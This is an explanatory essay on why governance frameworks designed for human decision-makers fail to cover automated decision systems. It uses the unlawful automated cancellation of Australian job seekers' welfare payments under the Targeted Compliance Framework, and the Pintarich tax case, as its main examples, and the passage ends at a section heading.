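# Why governance frameworks built for human decisions fail to cover decisions made by automated systems

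## How organisations govern decisions made by people

Banks, insurers, employers and government departments decide matters such as who gets a loan, whose claim succeeds and who has to pay money back. A governance framework is the set of roles, rules and checks an organisation uses to authorise and review such decisions and correct the bad ones. For a long time, staff made nearly all of these decisions, and the frameworks developed around human decision-makers.

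Software now makes many of the same decisions as people. An automated decision system is software that decides an outcome for a person or an organisation, either outright or unless someone intervenes. Such systems are not new and need not use artificial intelligence (AI). Australian law has allowed computer programs to make social security decisions since 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) list insurance, lending and hiring among the decisions that organisations now hand to algorithms, and ask how traditional governance breaks down when that happens. The answer depends on what traditional governance consists of, which is easiest to see in one decision by one official.

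### One refusal, from delegation to appeal

Suppose a man claims Australia's Disability Support Pension, and an officer at Services Australia, the federal benefits agency, refuses the claim because he has sent too little medical evidence. The case is invented, but the checks on the officer's decision are real, though some of the documents used to describe them here concern other legal powers or come from another country.

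The officer first needs the power to refuse. Typically a statute gives that power to a minister or a department head, who delegates it in writing. A land acquisition instrument from Australia's Department of Finance (2025) follows the usual form. It delegates the minister's power to "the person for the time being holding" a listed position, and that person stays subject to the minister's directions. This formal power to make a decision, whether it comes from a statute or an internal delegation, is called decision authority. It attaches to a position, which only a person can hold, and sometimes the rules exclude certain people. Under Services Australia's *HR Delegations 2026.1* (2026), which covers staffing powers, contractors, consultants and labour-hire workers do not count as holding a position even if they perform its duties. In a bank the equivalent is a lending limit, a sum above which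 a loan officer has to ask someone more senior.

The officer then reads the file, applying rules and weighing evidence. At some points the officer also has discretion, the freedom to choose between outcomes after considering the circumstances of the case. For instance, the officer may decide whether to give the man another fortnight to get a letter from his specialist. Caetano and colleagues describe the same arrangement in companies, where managers write the rules and let front-line staff use discretion when the rules are silent or unclear. They count the staff's common sense as a control, a check that prevents a wrong decision or detects it afterwards. An officer who sees that a rule is about to produce an absurd result can stop and ask. Discretion also allows prejudice and inconsistency, and Caetano and colleagues concede that an organisation that never measures its human decisions may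 have little idea how good they are.

Staff at Services Australia also record the reasons for rejecting a claim, using codes for grounds such as failure to supply documents, missing proof of identity and, in this man's case, insufficient medical evidence. They must document any later reassessment too. The code, the medical letters and the officer's notes form the decision record, which is the stored inputs, rules, output and human actions from which someone can reconstruct the decision. For software, the record must also include the version of the rules or model in use. The record of a human decision is often thin, but a manager can make up for that by asking the officer.

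Some decisions need more than one person's approval. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, sets the rules for federal agencies' internal checks. Under it, managers may require several levels of approval for riskier transactions. They must also consider separating duties, so that whoever authorises a payment does not also record it, review it and handle the money. Fraud then requires accomplices, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. An officer could probably refuse a routine pension claim alone, but a large business loan would normally need further approval.

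A checker may still pull the refusal for a quality sample. Under Services Australia's *Updating proficiency for QOL*, the share of work that checkers see in its Quality On Line program depends on who did it.

| Officer's level | Share of work checked | Correctness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 100% | below 85%, and all staff new to the work |
| Intermediate | 25% | 85% to under 95% |
| Proficient | 2% | 95% or higher |

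To move up a level, an officer needs at least two weeks on the work, 20 or more checked items and the correctness rate required for the next level. Proficient officers have a review every year. Lower accuracy, a long absence or a change of duties can return an officer to learner level. Software now handles the routine monthly updates, but Services Australia leaves this demotion to a manager's discretion. According to a 2011–12 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the checker looks at a sampled item before any payment goes out, then either releases it or returns it for correction.

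A proficient officer who closes 1,000 items a year and gets 5% of them wrong, the most the agency tolerates at that level, makes 50 errors. A random 2% sample covers 20 items and catches, on average, one of those errors, so it is close to useless for finding bad decisions. It works better for judging the officer, but only roughly, since someone who gets 10% of items wrong still has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 checks. The scheme makes sense only because officers are fairly consistent, so what a checker learns from 20 of their decisions more or less applies to the other 980.

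If the man complains, staff must reassess the decision if they find an error or receive information that would change it, according to Services Australia. He can ask a subject matter expert for an explanation or apply for a formal review, in which an Authorised Review Officer examines the decision again and tries to contact him (Services Australia, *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*). The reviewer must have had no part in the original decision, according to a legal handbook text, *Review, appeal and Freedom of Information* (Shaw and Anagnos, 2005). It adds that staff often encourage people to talk to the original decision-maker first, which assumes there is one. If the review goes against him, he can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body. The agency must then give him and the tribunal a full statement of reasons and a copy of every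 relevant document, a duty that AustLII's *Social security appeals process* describes for the tribunal's predecessor. Some decisions don't get all of these steps. For example, Services Australia offers no formal review of its COVID-19 disaster payments.

Finally, organisations hold the officer accountable. Under the Green Book, managers do this through performance appraisals and discipline, and GAO describes a range of measures starting with informal feedback from a supervisor. Under the same standards, managers should also watch for excessive pressure, because staff with unrealistic targets cut corners. These measures are designed for someone who can learn from correction, tire under a workload and worry about losing their job.

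### The three lines

Most large organisations use some form of the same division of labour, and *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020) sets out the current version. People in the first line, such as a bank's lending officers and their managers, serve clients and manage the risks that come with doing so. People in the second line, such as credit risk and compliance staff, advise the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are working.

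Authority to make decisions passes from the board through management to the front line, and reports go back up. Caetano and colleagues identify four things that can go wrong along the way: a bad strategy, a bad rule, a failure to follow a good rule, or a poor use of discretion. Someone in the three lines is responsible for catching each of these. The IIA's 2020 paper opens with "Organizations are human undertakings", and its definitions of the governing body and of internal audit both begin with "Those individuals", wording that was unremarkable at the time.

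### Responsibility for a task, accountability for an outcome

The argument about automated systems depends on the difference between "responsible" and "accountable", which are often used as synonyms in everyday speech. Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. The clerk who scans the man's medical letters is responsible for legible scans, and has done the job if the scans are legible, even if the refusal that follows is a bad one.

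The standard reference on accountability is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include a fine, an embarrassing press conference, or the forum blocking or amending the decision. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

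This definition covers the pension refusal well. The officer must give reasons, the reviewer or tribunal can question them and overturn the decision, and the officer's manager can act on the result. The delegation and the second signature are controls rather than accountability, because they shape the decision before it takes effect and Bovens treats accountability as happening afterwards.

He also describes why it fails among people. Many people contribute to a policy, some of them leave, and outsiders cannot work out who did what. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Forums respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for their own part. Courts often choose the organisation because then they do not have to search for a culprit. Even without software, an organisation can therefore be fully accountable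 to a court while nobody inside it has to explain the decision to anybody.

A system owner is responsible for keeping the software running, secure and within budget. A decision owner is the named person accountable for what the system decides while it is in use. One person can hold both roles. But someone can do the system owner's job perfectly, with no outages and no overspending, while every decision the system makes is wrong. Something close to decision ownership already exists for human work. Under GAO's Green Book, senior people may delegate responsibility for internal control to those below them, but they keep ownership of the overall responsibility.

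### Three kinds of automated decision system

Automated systems that follow fixed rules are the oldest kind. Australia's Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a system that calculates a person's rate of payment from a formula in legislation, and reports that most automated decision-making in the federal government is of this relatively simple kind. People write every rule in advance, and anyone with the rules and the inputs can redo the calculation by hand, so a mistake can usually be traced to a programmer who misread or mistyped the law.

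In the lending example that Caetano and colleagues use, developers build a scoring model by running a learning algorithm over the records of customers who did and did not repay. The model turns a new applicant's transaction history into a probability of repayment, which the bank uses to decide who gets a loan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average only when p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 9,000, which means p must be above 0.9. The bank therefore refuses an applicant at 0.89. Somebody chose the data, the objective and perhaps the cut-off, but nobody considered this applicant. The bank is also slow to learn whether its model is any good. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that in fraud detection and credit scoring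 the true outcome arrives days to months after the decision. The bank never learns the outcome for refused applicants, because they have no loan to repay.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and accounts, with little human direction. In a hypothetical example, a retailer gives an agent access to its order database, email and payment system, and tells it to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a parcel never came. The agent looks up the order, checks the courier's tracking page, finds a delivery scan, refuses the refund, emails the customer and closes the case. The retailer's staff wrote an instruction in ordinary language and set the permissions on the accounts, but no programmer specified that sequence of steps, and the agent might have taken different ones if the tracking result had been different.

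AI and automated decision-making overlap, but they are not the same. The fixed-rules system automates decisions without AI. A program that compares a face with a passport photograph may well use AI, but it only assists if an officer then makes the decision. Lawyers draw a finer distinction, because in administrative law a "decision" generally has to be final or operative.

### The argument in five premises

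The claim that frameworks for human decisions fail to cover automated ones can be set out as follows.

1. Frameworks control decisions by controlling the people who make them. In the pension case the delegation names who may decide, the quality sample tracks a particular officer's accuracy, and discipline falls on that officer. Organisations do use automated controls as well, such as a program that rejects an impossible date, and GAO considers these generally more reliable than manual ones. The premise concerns the decision itself, and how far the checks on it depend on there being a decision-maker to instruct, question and correct.

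2. An automated system decides without a person at the points where those frameworks act. Caetano and colleagues picture the front line giving way to a team of developers and a "team of machines". People still write the rules, choose the cut-off and buy the software, so the premise does not require that humans be absent altogether. It requires that nobody exercises judgement between the input and the outcome, as when Australian job seekers lost income support automatically although the law required consideration of their circumstances, the subject of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Where an organisation keeps real human oversight, meaning a person with the power to examine, change or stop what the system decides, the premise is false of that system.

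3. Organisations assign responsibility for delivering and running the system, not for what it decides. There is a project manager, a supplier and a system owner, but no decision owner. The extreme case is a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision has been made and nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. This premise is about habit, and an organisation could falsify it tomorrow by naming someone.

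4. Organisations introduce and change systems faster than they revise roles and checks. The measure here is governance readiness: whether a decision owner, controls, records and the power to stop the system are in place when it goes live. A gap that closes within weeks of launch would be a nuisance. The argument needs one that persists, or that reopens with every new version.

5. People therefore notice the gap mainly when an outsider asks who decided and why. The outsider is one of Bovens's forums: a tribunal, an auditor, a reporter, or simply the man whose claim failed. The reasoning is that front-line staff used to hear complaints directly and pass them on, while an automated system may be worse at receiving them, a difference that Caetano and colleagues also point out. Of the five this is the easiest to give up. If internal auditors turned out to find most such gaps before anyone outside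 did, the gaps would still have been there.

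## How Australian welfare payments were cancelled without a lawful decision

Between April 2022 and July 2024, a government computer system cancelled the income support of 964 Australian job seekers without anyone making the decision the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, obtained emails and explanations from the two agencies involved and published his findings in August 2025. The findings are detailed enough about who knew what, and when, to make this a good case for testing the five premises.

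The cancellations happened under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a penalty scheme that began in July 2018 for people who must look for work in return for income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the computer system behind it. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Most job seekers also deal with a provider, an outside organisation contracted by DEWR that helps them find work and reports them if they do not meet their obligations.

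### How a job seeker reached cancellation

Job seekers have to agree to a plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. Anyone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. People who get five demerits within six months enter what DEWR calls the Penalty Zone if two reviews also find them capable of doing the tasks. There, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 the main payment was normally between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, and researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

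After each failure in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia officer investigated and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence. If the officer accepted the excuse, the payment continued. If not, the officer recorded the failure, and on a third failure the software cancelled the payment immediately.

Until 2022 this design matched the law. The statute provided that the secretary of the department "must" cancel the payment if the person had persistently failed to meet the obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Once the officer had found that both conditions were met, there was nothing left to decide, so a program could cancel the payment.

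### From "must" to "may"

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". The government said in its explanatory memorandum that a penalty might have no practical effect or might otherwise be "not the appropriate response to the person's failure". One example was a job seeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. An officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to decide whether this person, in these circumstances, should lose the payment.

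Nobody at either agency told the officers to consider using their discretion, and nobody changed the software. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Apart from one legal instrument, the policies and procedures stayed as they were. The program kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and the law treated each computer cancellation as the secretary's decision. The Ombudsman found that the system had constrained officers from using their discretion and that they had never begun to consider it. He concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

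The cancellations affected 964 people. Some news sites have printed 9,642 because the footnote mark "2" after the Ombudsman's figure joins the number when the text is copied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), counts 985 cancellations, so some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, against an average of 16% of people in the employment program. For 24% of those affected, the agencies had recorded a vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy, that an officer with discretion would have had reason to consider.

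### Four missed chances

DEWR had the amendment drafted in 2021. Its policy team knew that software carried out the cancellations and assumed that the department's lawyers knew this too. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. According to DEWR, the lawyers had "never designed" the amendment "to support automation of decisions". The new clause did not fit the automated process that the policy team wanted to keep, and neither team asked the other about it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman faulted the policy team for an incomplete briefing. He also faulted the lawyers for not asking how officers made cancellation decisions in practice, which he thought the broad new discretion should have prompted them to do. He recommended that staff receive, at the start of any drafting process, a short guide stating who is responsible for checking that automated systems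 comply with administrative law.

Services Australia came closer to spotting the problem. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill and an email explaining that "must" would become "may" to allow flexibility. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR repeated by email that the bill would support existing processes without changing them. It also recorded its understanding that Services Australia had identified no impacts, and offered to reassess if any turned up. Services Australia raised nothing further, and could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its view. The bill went to Parliament a month later in a large, hurriedly prepared package, and the Ombudsman accepted that agencies do not always control such timetables. DEWR said it had also consulted other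 departments but produced no evidence of this, and those departments would not have known about the automation unless DEWR had told them.

Once the amendment was in force, quality checks might still have exposed the error. DEWR reviewed demerits and the histories of people entering the Penalty Zone, trained decision-makers and tested its software before each release. Services Australia's quality-checking system covered whether decisions had support in legislation. The Ombudsman found that DEWR's reviews and training dealt mainly with the content of decisions people made, and he could not be satisfied that its software tests compared the system with the law. The tests compared the software with DEWR's business rules, the department's written account of what the system should do, which still reflected "must". Testing only at software releases was also unlikely to catch this kind of error, because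 the change in April 2022 was to the law rather than the software.

Checkers at Services Australia believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancellation would not have looked like an error to them. Checking more files would not have helped, because all 985 cancellations had the same defect. A checker could have found it in any one file by asking who had decided to cancel that person's payment, but could have passed every file by asking only whether the officer had judged the person's excuse correctly.

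Parliament had added the remaining safeguard to the same Act, a requirement that DEWR's secretary make a Digital Protections Framework. This would be a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The Act set no deadline. DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme, it postponed them so that they would match a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have made the rules and revised them later. DEWR answered that many of the protections already existed in practice.

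The draft rules required reasonable steps to assure the quality of technological processes, and the Ombudsman thought that building such safeguards into DEWR's work could have reduced the risk of such cancellations. That is plausible but hard to prove, because staff who were sure that the amendment changed nothing might have certified the system as compliant under the new rules too.

### Seventeen months unnoticed, ten more to stop

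In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice. It received a draft in March 2024, and the secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

The Ombudsman said that the draft advice in March 2024 gave DEWR enough to act on, though he did not say it should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. In his view, by carrying on until July, DEWR passed the risk to job seekers when it could have carried it itself. It made no announcement in July and briefed his office only in late November. The secretary described the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending a letter warning job seekers that another failure could end their payment.

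A further 45 people, who are not part of the 964, lost their payments after DEWR had ordered a stop. They came under a different provision, which ends the payment of someone whose support is already suspended and who does not get back in touch within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024 after finding that the system did not follow the law there either. It had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less than they were due. The person with authority to stop the system had given the order, but the software cancelled the 45 payments anyway. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks.

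### Deloitte's assurance review

DEWR engaged the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to compare the computer system with the department's policy and business rules. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte declined to give assurance about the system's decisions, the business rules or the arrangements for governing them.

Deloitte found that programmers had repeatedly written fixes directly into the code, bypassing the rules engine that was supposed to hold the logic. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, with no full register of dependencies. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had no dedicated budget for maintaining the core system, which Deloitte thought explained only part of the system's decline. Deloitte also found no evidence that the system had ever had a function for exercising discretion.

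DEWR had by then disclosed three incidents affecting 1,326 people, which it called IT defects. Deloitte disputed that label because in two of them the code had worked as designed, and staff had made the mistake when they turned the policy into system logic in 2018. The third occurred when DEWR introduced a new error while fixing the earlier one, and wrongly penalised 73 people. Deloitte said its analysis had made it more confident in the software's technical stability but less confident in the compliance logic.

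According to Deloitte, the framework lacked an adequate three lines model for managing risk, and its assurance work was "disjointed and reactive". It had no enforced process for systematically reviewing individual case decisions, and the department would have struggled to justify those decisions to the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Nobody at the centre had end-to-end responsibility for monitoring the combined effect of successive policy and software changes.

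The Ombudsman's timeline illustrates this last finding. DEWR's IT staff identified the first error, which kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, in April 2020. Program staff found wrong penalties in July 2023, and DEWR released the fix that August and September. Deloitte says the same defects went undetected until July 2023. Both accounts could be true if the IT staff's knowledge never reached the people responsible for the penalties.

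Deloitte also made the best argument for the system, which is that it makes few errors. The system handles more than 640,000 cases a month, and the 1,326 confirmed victims over five years amount to an error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing. On that basis, Deloitte advised against suspending the whole framework.

The comparison with human error is weaker than it looks. The system's rate falls below 0.01% only if the divisor is every case in every month, about 38 million over five years, and in most of those months the person received no financial penalty. As a share of one month's caseload, the same 1,326 people come to about 0.2%. The human error rate comes from research largely on spreadsheet errors, which has little to do with judging whether somebody should lose a benefit. More importantly, the count leaves out the 964, because Deloitte's brief excluded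 the legal validity of decisions. DEWR later reviewed every cancellation made under the amended provision during the period, and the Ombudsman treated them all as unlawful, which makes the error rate for that kind of decision 100%.

Deloitte reissued its own statement on 26 September 2025 to correct errors in the citations and reference list of the 18 June version. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the findings, but its note did not explain how the errors had arisen. The longer final report needed another round of corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

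The wrong references in Deloitte's review are a reason for caution about its academic comparisons. Its governance findings rest mostly on DEWR's documents and interviews with DEWR staff, which outsiders cannot check. However, DEWR also acknowledged, in its response to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, that governance and assurance for the framework were fragmented across its legal, policy and operational areas and did not adequately support such a complex system.

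### Compensation and the restart

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. Its reviewers therefore had to reconstruct, up to three years later, a judgement that nobody had made at the time. In his December 2025 report, the Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because job seekers who disagreed had to find old information to correct the agencies' mistake. The first letters did not tell people when or why their payment had been cancelled.

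By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. If its reviewers applied the test as DEWR described it, about two-thirds of those affected would have kept their payments had someone considered their circumstances.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also criticised decisions that people made earlier in the process. Services Australia officers often relied on thin, generic notes from providers to judge whether a job seeker could meet the obligations. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that a person was not capable of meeting them rested on information the person had only just disclosed. Outcomes depended heavily on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves to an officer they had never met.

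The government then agreed to pay for human decision-makers. Under plans in DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person will consider a job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness or family violence, before any payment is reduced or cancelled for failure to meet obligations. In August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failure would stay on hold until about the first quarter of 2027 while DEWR put the safeguards in place.

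Other parts have already restarted. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations for missing the four-week reconnection deadline and suspensions for refusing work. The same month, it began inviting people in batches to claim compensation. The Digital Protections Framework, which Parliament required in 2022, was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

Welfare and legal groups on DEWR's own reference group opposed the restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, one of them, the Antipoverty Centre (2026), put cancellations under the resumed rules at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. Another member, the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has noted the concerns about reconnection cancellations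 but has not investigated them. If the estimate is even roughly right, the 964 are the best-documented cases but only a small part of the problem.

### How the five premises fare

The case most clearly supports the claim that frameworks control decisions by controlling the people who make them. Both agencies trained officers, wrote guidance for them and reviewed their decisions. Where software took over from the officer, those checks had nothing to apply to.

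This case complicates the claim that a system decides without a person at the points where the frameworks apply. An officer took part in all 985 cancellations, but one particular judgement was missing. The officer's involvement earlier in the process probably made this harder to notice, since a manager who asked whether a human was involved would have been told yes.

Deloitte found nobody with end-to-end responsibility, and a known error stayed in the system for three years. Yet the law treated the cancellations as the secretary's decisions, and the secretary answered for them to the Senate. The department had an accountable person at the top but lacked clear ownership further down, where someone might have noticed that the software no longer matched the statute.

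The premise that organisations change systems faster than they revise roles and checks fits the main error badly, because the software was not updated when the law changed. It better fits the botched repair that penalised 73 people. The gap in safeguards has lasted, though, and the Digital Protections Framework is still unfinished.

Outside lawyers whom DEWR was paying to work on something else found the unlawful cancellations. This only partly supports the idea that people notice the gap mainly when an outsider asks who decided. No tribunal or complainant exposed the error first. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, raised its concerns with the Ombudsman in December 2024, five months after the pause. DEWR's own staff found the other software errors.

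The cancellations could fairly be called a human failure. People wrote "may" when they wanted to keep "must", dropped a good question after one meeting, and waited from March to July despite having draft advice. The software worked as it had been designed to in 2018. Officers following an unrevised manual could have cancelled the same payments by hand, and the Ombudsman's finding that officers never used the discretion suggests that many would have. But automation did remove one safeguard. In a manual process, officers would have had to make each of the 985 cancellations over 27 months themselves, and one of them might have checked the current wording of the Act or objected to cutting off somebody who was homeless. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have.

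## Who makes the decision when a system produces the outcome

The 985 unlawful welfare cancellations were legally the decisions of a departmental secretary, although a computer program carried them out. Whether that description is sensible depends on what counts as a decision and who can make one, and branches of law differ on both.

In Australian administrative law, which governs how officials use public powers, a conclusion reached on the way to a final decision usually doesn't count as a decision itself. The decision-maker is whoever holds the power under the statute. European data protection law considers how seriously an outcome affects a person and how much a human contributed to it. Contract law hardly needs the concept of a decision. A court asks whether one party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to think it had agreed, and what that party privately intended rarely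 matters.

### The letter in Pintarich

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest on unpaid tax. His accountant asked the ATO to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an ATO officer, who discussed it with both men by phone. Celantano thought they had agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax now while the ATO considered whether to waive the interest. Pintarich may well have thought that one payment would end the matter. He asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money.

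Celantano typed some details into one of hundreds of templates in the ATO's system, which generated a letter and sent it from another office without him reading it. The letter accepted a lump sum of $839,115.43 and stated that this included interest. Accountants Daily later reported that the system had not let Celantano change the wording or the interest calculation. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time, but the payment was about $318,000 less than the November total. In May 2016 the ATO agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

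Pintarich argued that the ATO had already waived the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the question again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him, two judges to one, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him about what the letter meant, but held that a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano, the officer handling the case, had thought about the payment date but had never reached a conclusion about the interest. He had the legal power to waive all of it, but mistakenly believed that waivers above $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval.

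The two majority judges took their test from a case about a refugee tribunal. Everyone in that case accepted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final. The judges accepted that the test might not suit every issue and that the result might look unfair to Pintarich, but they thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. On that test, which is similar to the approach in contract law, the letter was a decision. He compared it to a letter that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. He also found it artificial for the ATO to stand by the payment arrangement in the letter and disown the rest. He wrote that the expectation that a decision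 involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only when someone asked for a review.

On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal was too unlikely to succeed (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Anna Huggins (2018) called the refusal a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is. She also doubted that such cases would stay rare, given how many agencies were automating.

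The ruling is narrower than it may sound, because a human officer had the file, the software only wrote a letter, and the case did not involve a statute that let a program decide. The majority did not hold that a program can never make a decision. But they did let an agency disown a letter that it had sent in its own name and that they read as a waiver. Pintarich lost a favourable outcome, but the same reasoning applied to an automatic refusal could leave a person with no decision to appeal. In a 2025 submission to the Attorney-General's Department, Sarah Sacher and Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, proposed changing the law so that automation would not count against treating something as a decision.

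### Provisions that make the output somebody's decision

Australia's Parliament had already dealt with this problem by statute for many systems. Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the secretary arrange for the use of computer programs under the secretary's control for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. A deeming provision then treats the program's decision as the secretary's own. The Migration Act has given the minister a similar power since 2001, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions.

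Under a deeming provision, the secretary can't disown the program's output as the ATO disowned its letter, and the affected person has a decision to challenge and an official to name. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), guidance for public servants who commission federal bills, requires express legislative authority before a system can make a decision under an Act. The bill must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. But the office also allows the entity itself to be the nominee where it has its own legal personality, which largely defeats the purpose of requiring a natural person. The office bases the choice of nominee on who holds the power under the legislation, and its criteria don't include whether that person understands the system or has time to examine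 it.

Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, the minister may arrange for computer programs to take administrative action that is the minister's responsibility, but the secretary controls those programs. One official's power can therefore be exercised through software that another official controls.

Britain's Social Security Act 1998 comes closer to giving software its own authority to decide. Its section on the *Use of computers* allows a decision of the Secretary of State to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer in that clause answers for the computer's operation, which is more like a system owner's job than a decision owner's. The decision still falls to the Secretary of State, since a computer can't appear before a tribunal or be dismissed.

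The law has long treated some decisions as a minister's own even though the minister never saw them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials could use a minister's powers without the minister's personal attention, since no minister could read every file. Under *Carltona*, an official still considered the matter. A provision that deems a program's output to be the secretary's decision seems similar, but it applies even when nobody has considered the matter.

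Under section 6A, all 985 welfare cancellations legally had a human decision-maker, but every one was still unlawful. The law often attributes a system's decision to a person, which makes it easy to overlook that no person actually made it.

### Why discretion is the hard part

The absence of a human decision-maker matters less when the law leaves no choice than when it requires someone to use discretion in weighing the particular case. If a payment is due to every applicant over 18, for example, a program can check the date of birth, and a clerk would add nothing except perhaps a question about an illegible document.

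The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for agencies, lists the signs of discretion in a statute: the word "may", a standard such as "fit and proper person", a choice between several outcomes, and a requirement that the decision-maker be satisfied of something. In each case, establishing the facts does not settle the result, because the decision-maker still has to decide how much weight each fact deserves.

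Under the Australian tax provision that Celantano never applied, the ATO may waive interest if special circumstances make it fair and reasonable, or if it is "otherwise appropriate". Suppose the ATO programmed a system to waive interest for anyone who had spent at least 14 days in hospital before the tax was due. A woman spends ten days in hospital, comes home and loses her records in a flood, and the program refuses her. The 14-day rule may be a reasonable guideline, but the refusal would be open to challenge because nobody considered whether to depart from it. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. Adding a rule about floods would help her but not the next person with an unlisted problem, and "otherwise appropriate" is meant to cover circumstances that nobody thought to list.

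Australia's Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, concluded in 2004 that systems that make decisions, rather than help a person make them, generally suit only non-discretionary matters. The Ombudsman's guide still relies on that advice. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the guide advises against automating discretions without first getting independent external legal advice. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), an earlier version of the drafting guidance, tied the risk of automating a decision to the amount of "human cognition" it needs. The March 2026 version dropped that phrase and separates objective criteria from the exercise of judgement. Its examples of judgement include whether someone has made reasonable efforts, which welfare agencies constantly have to decide. Agencies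 that want to automate such decisions must consult the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees will check the bill for fettering of discretion.

There are reasonable arguments for automating decisions. Officers also use rules of thumb, and one who never departs from the manual fetters their discretion as surely as a program does. The Attorney-General's Department points out that automation can treat similar cases identically and reduce human bias, and that AI may be able to consider more factors than a simple rules-based system. Its example is a model that learns from earlier applications whether a purpose is charitable. Such a model might well be more consistent than a group of officers, but it would infer its answer from other people's cases, and no Australian court has said clearly whether that amounts to considering the applicant's own case.

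A partial solution is to let the software approve the clear cases and send everything else to a person. The department mentions noise certificates for drones, where a system can automatically approve low-risk applications. This works when a mistaken approval does little harm. A person still has to decide the difficult cases, which are usually the slow and expensive ones the agency wanted to save money on.

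### Where the discretion goes

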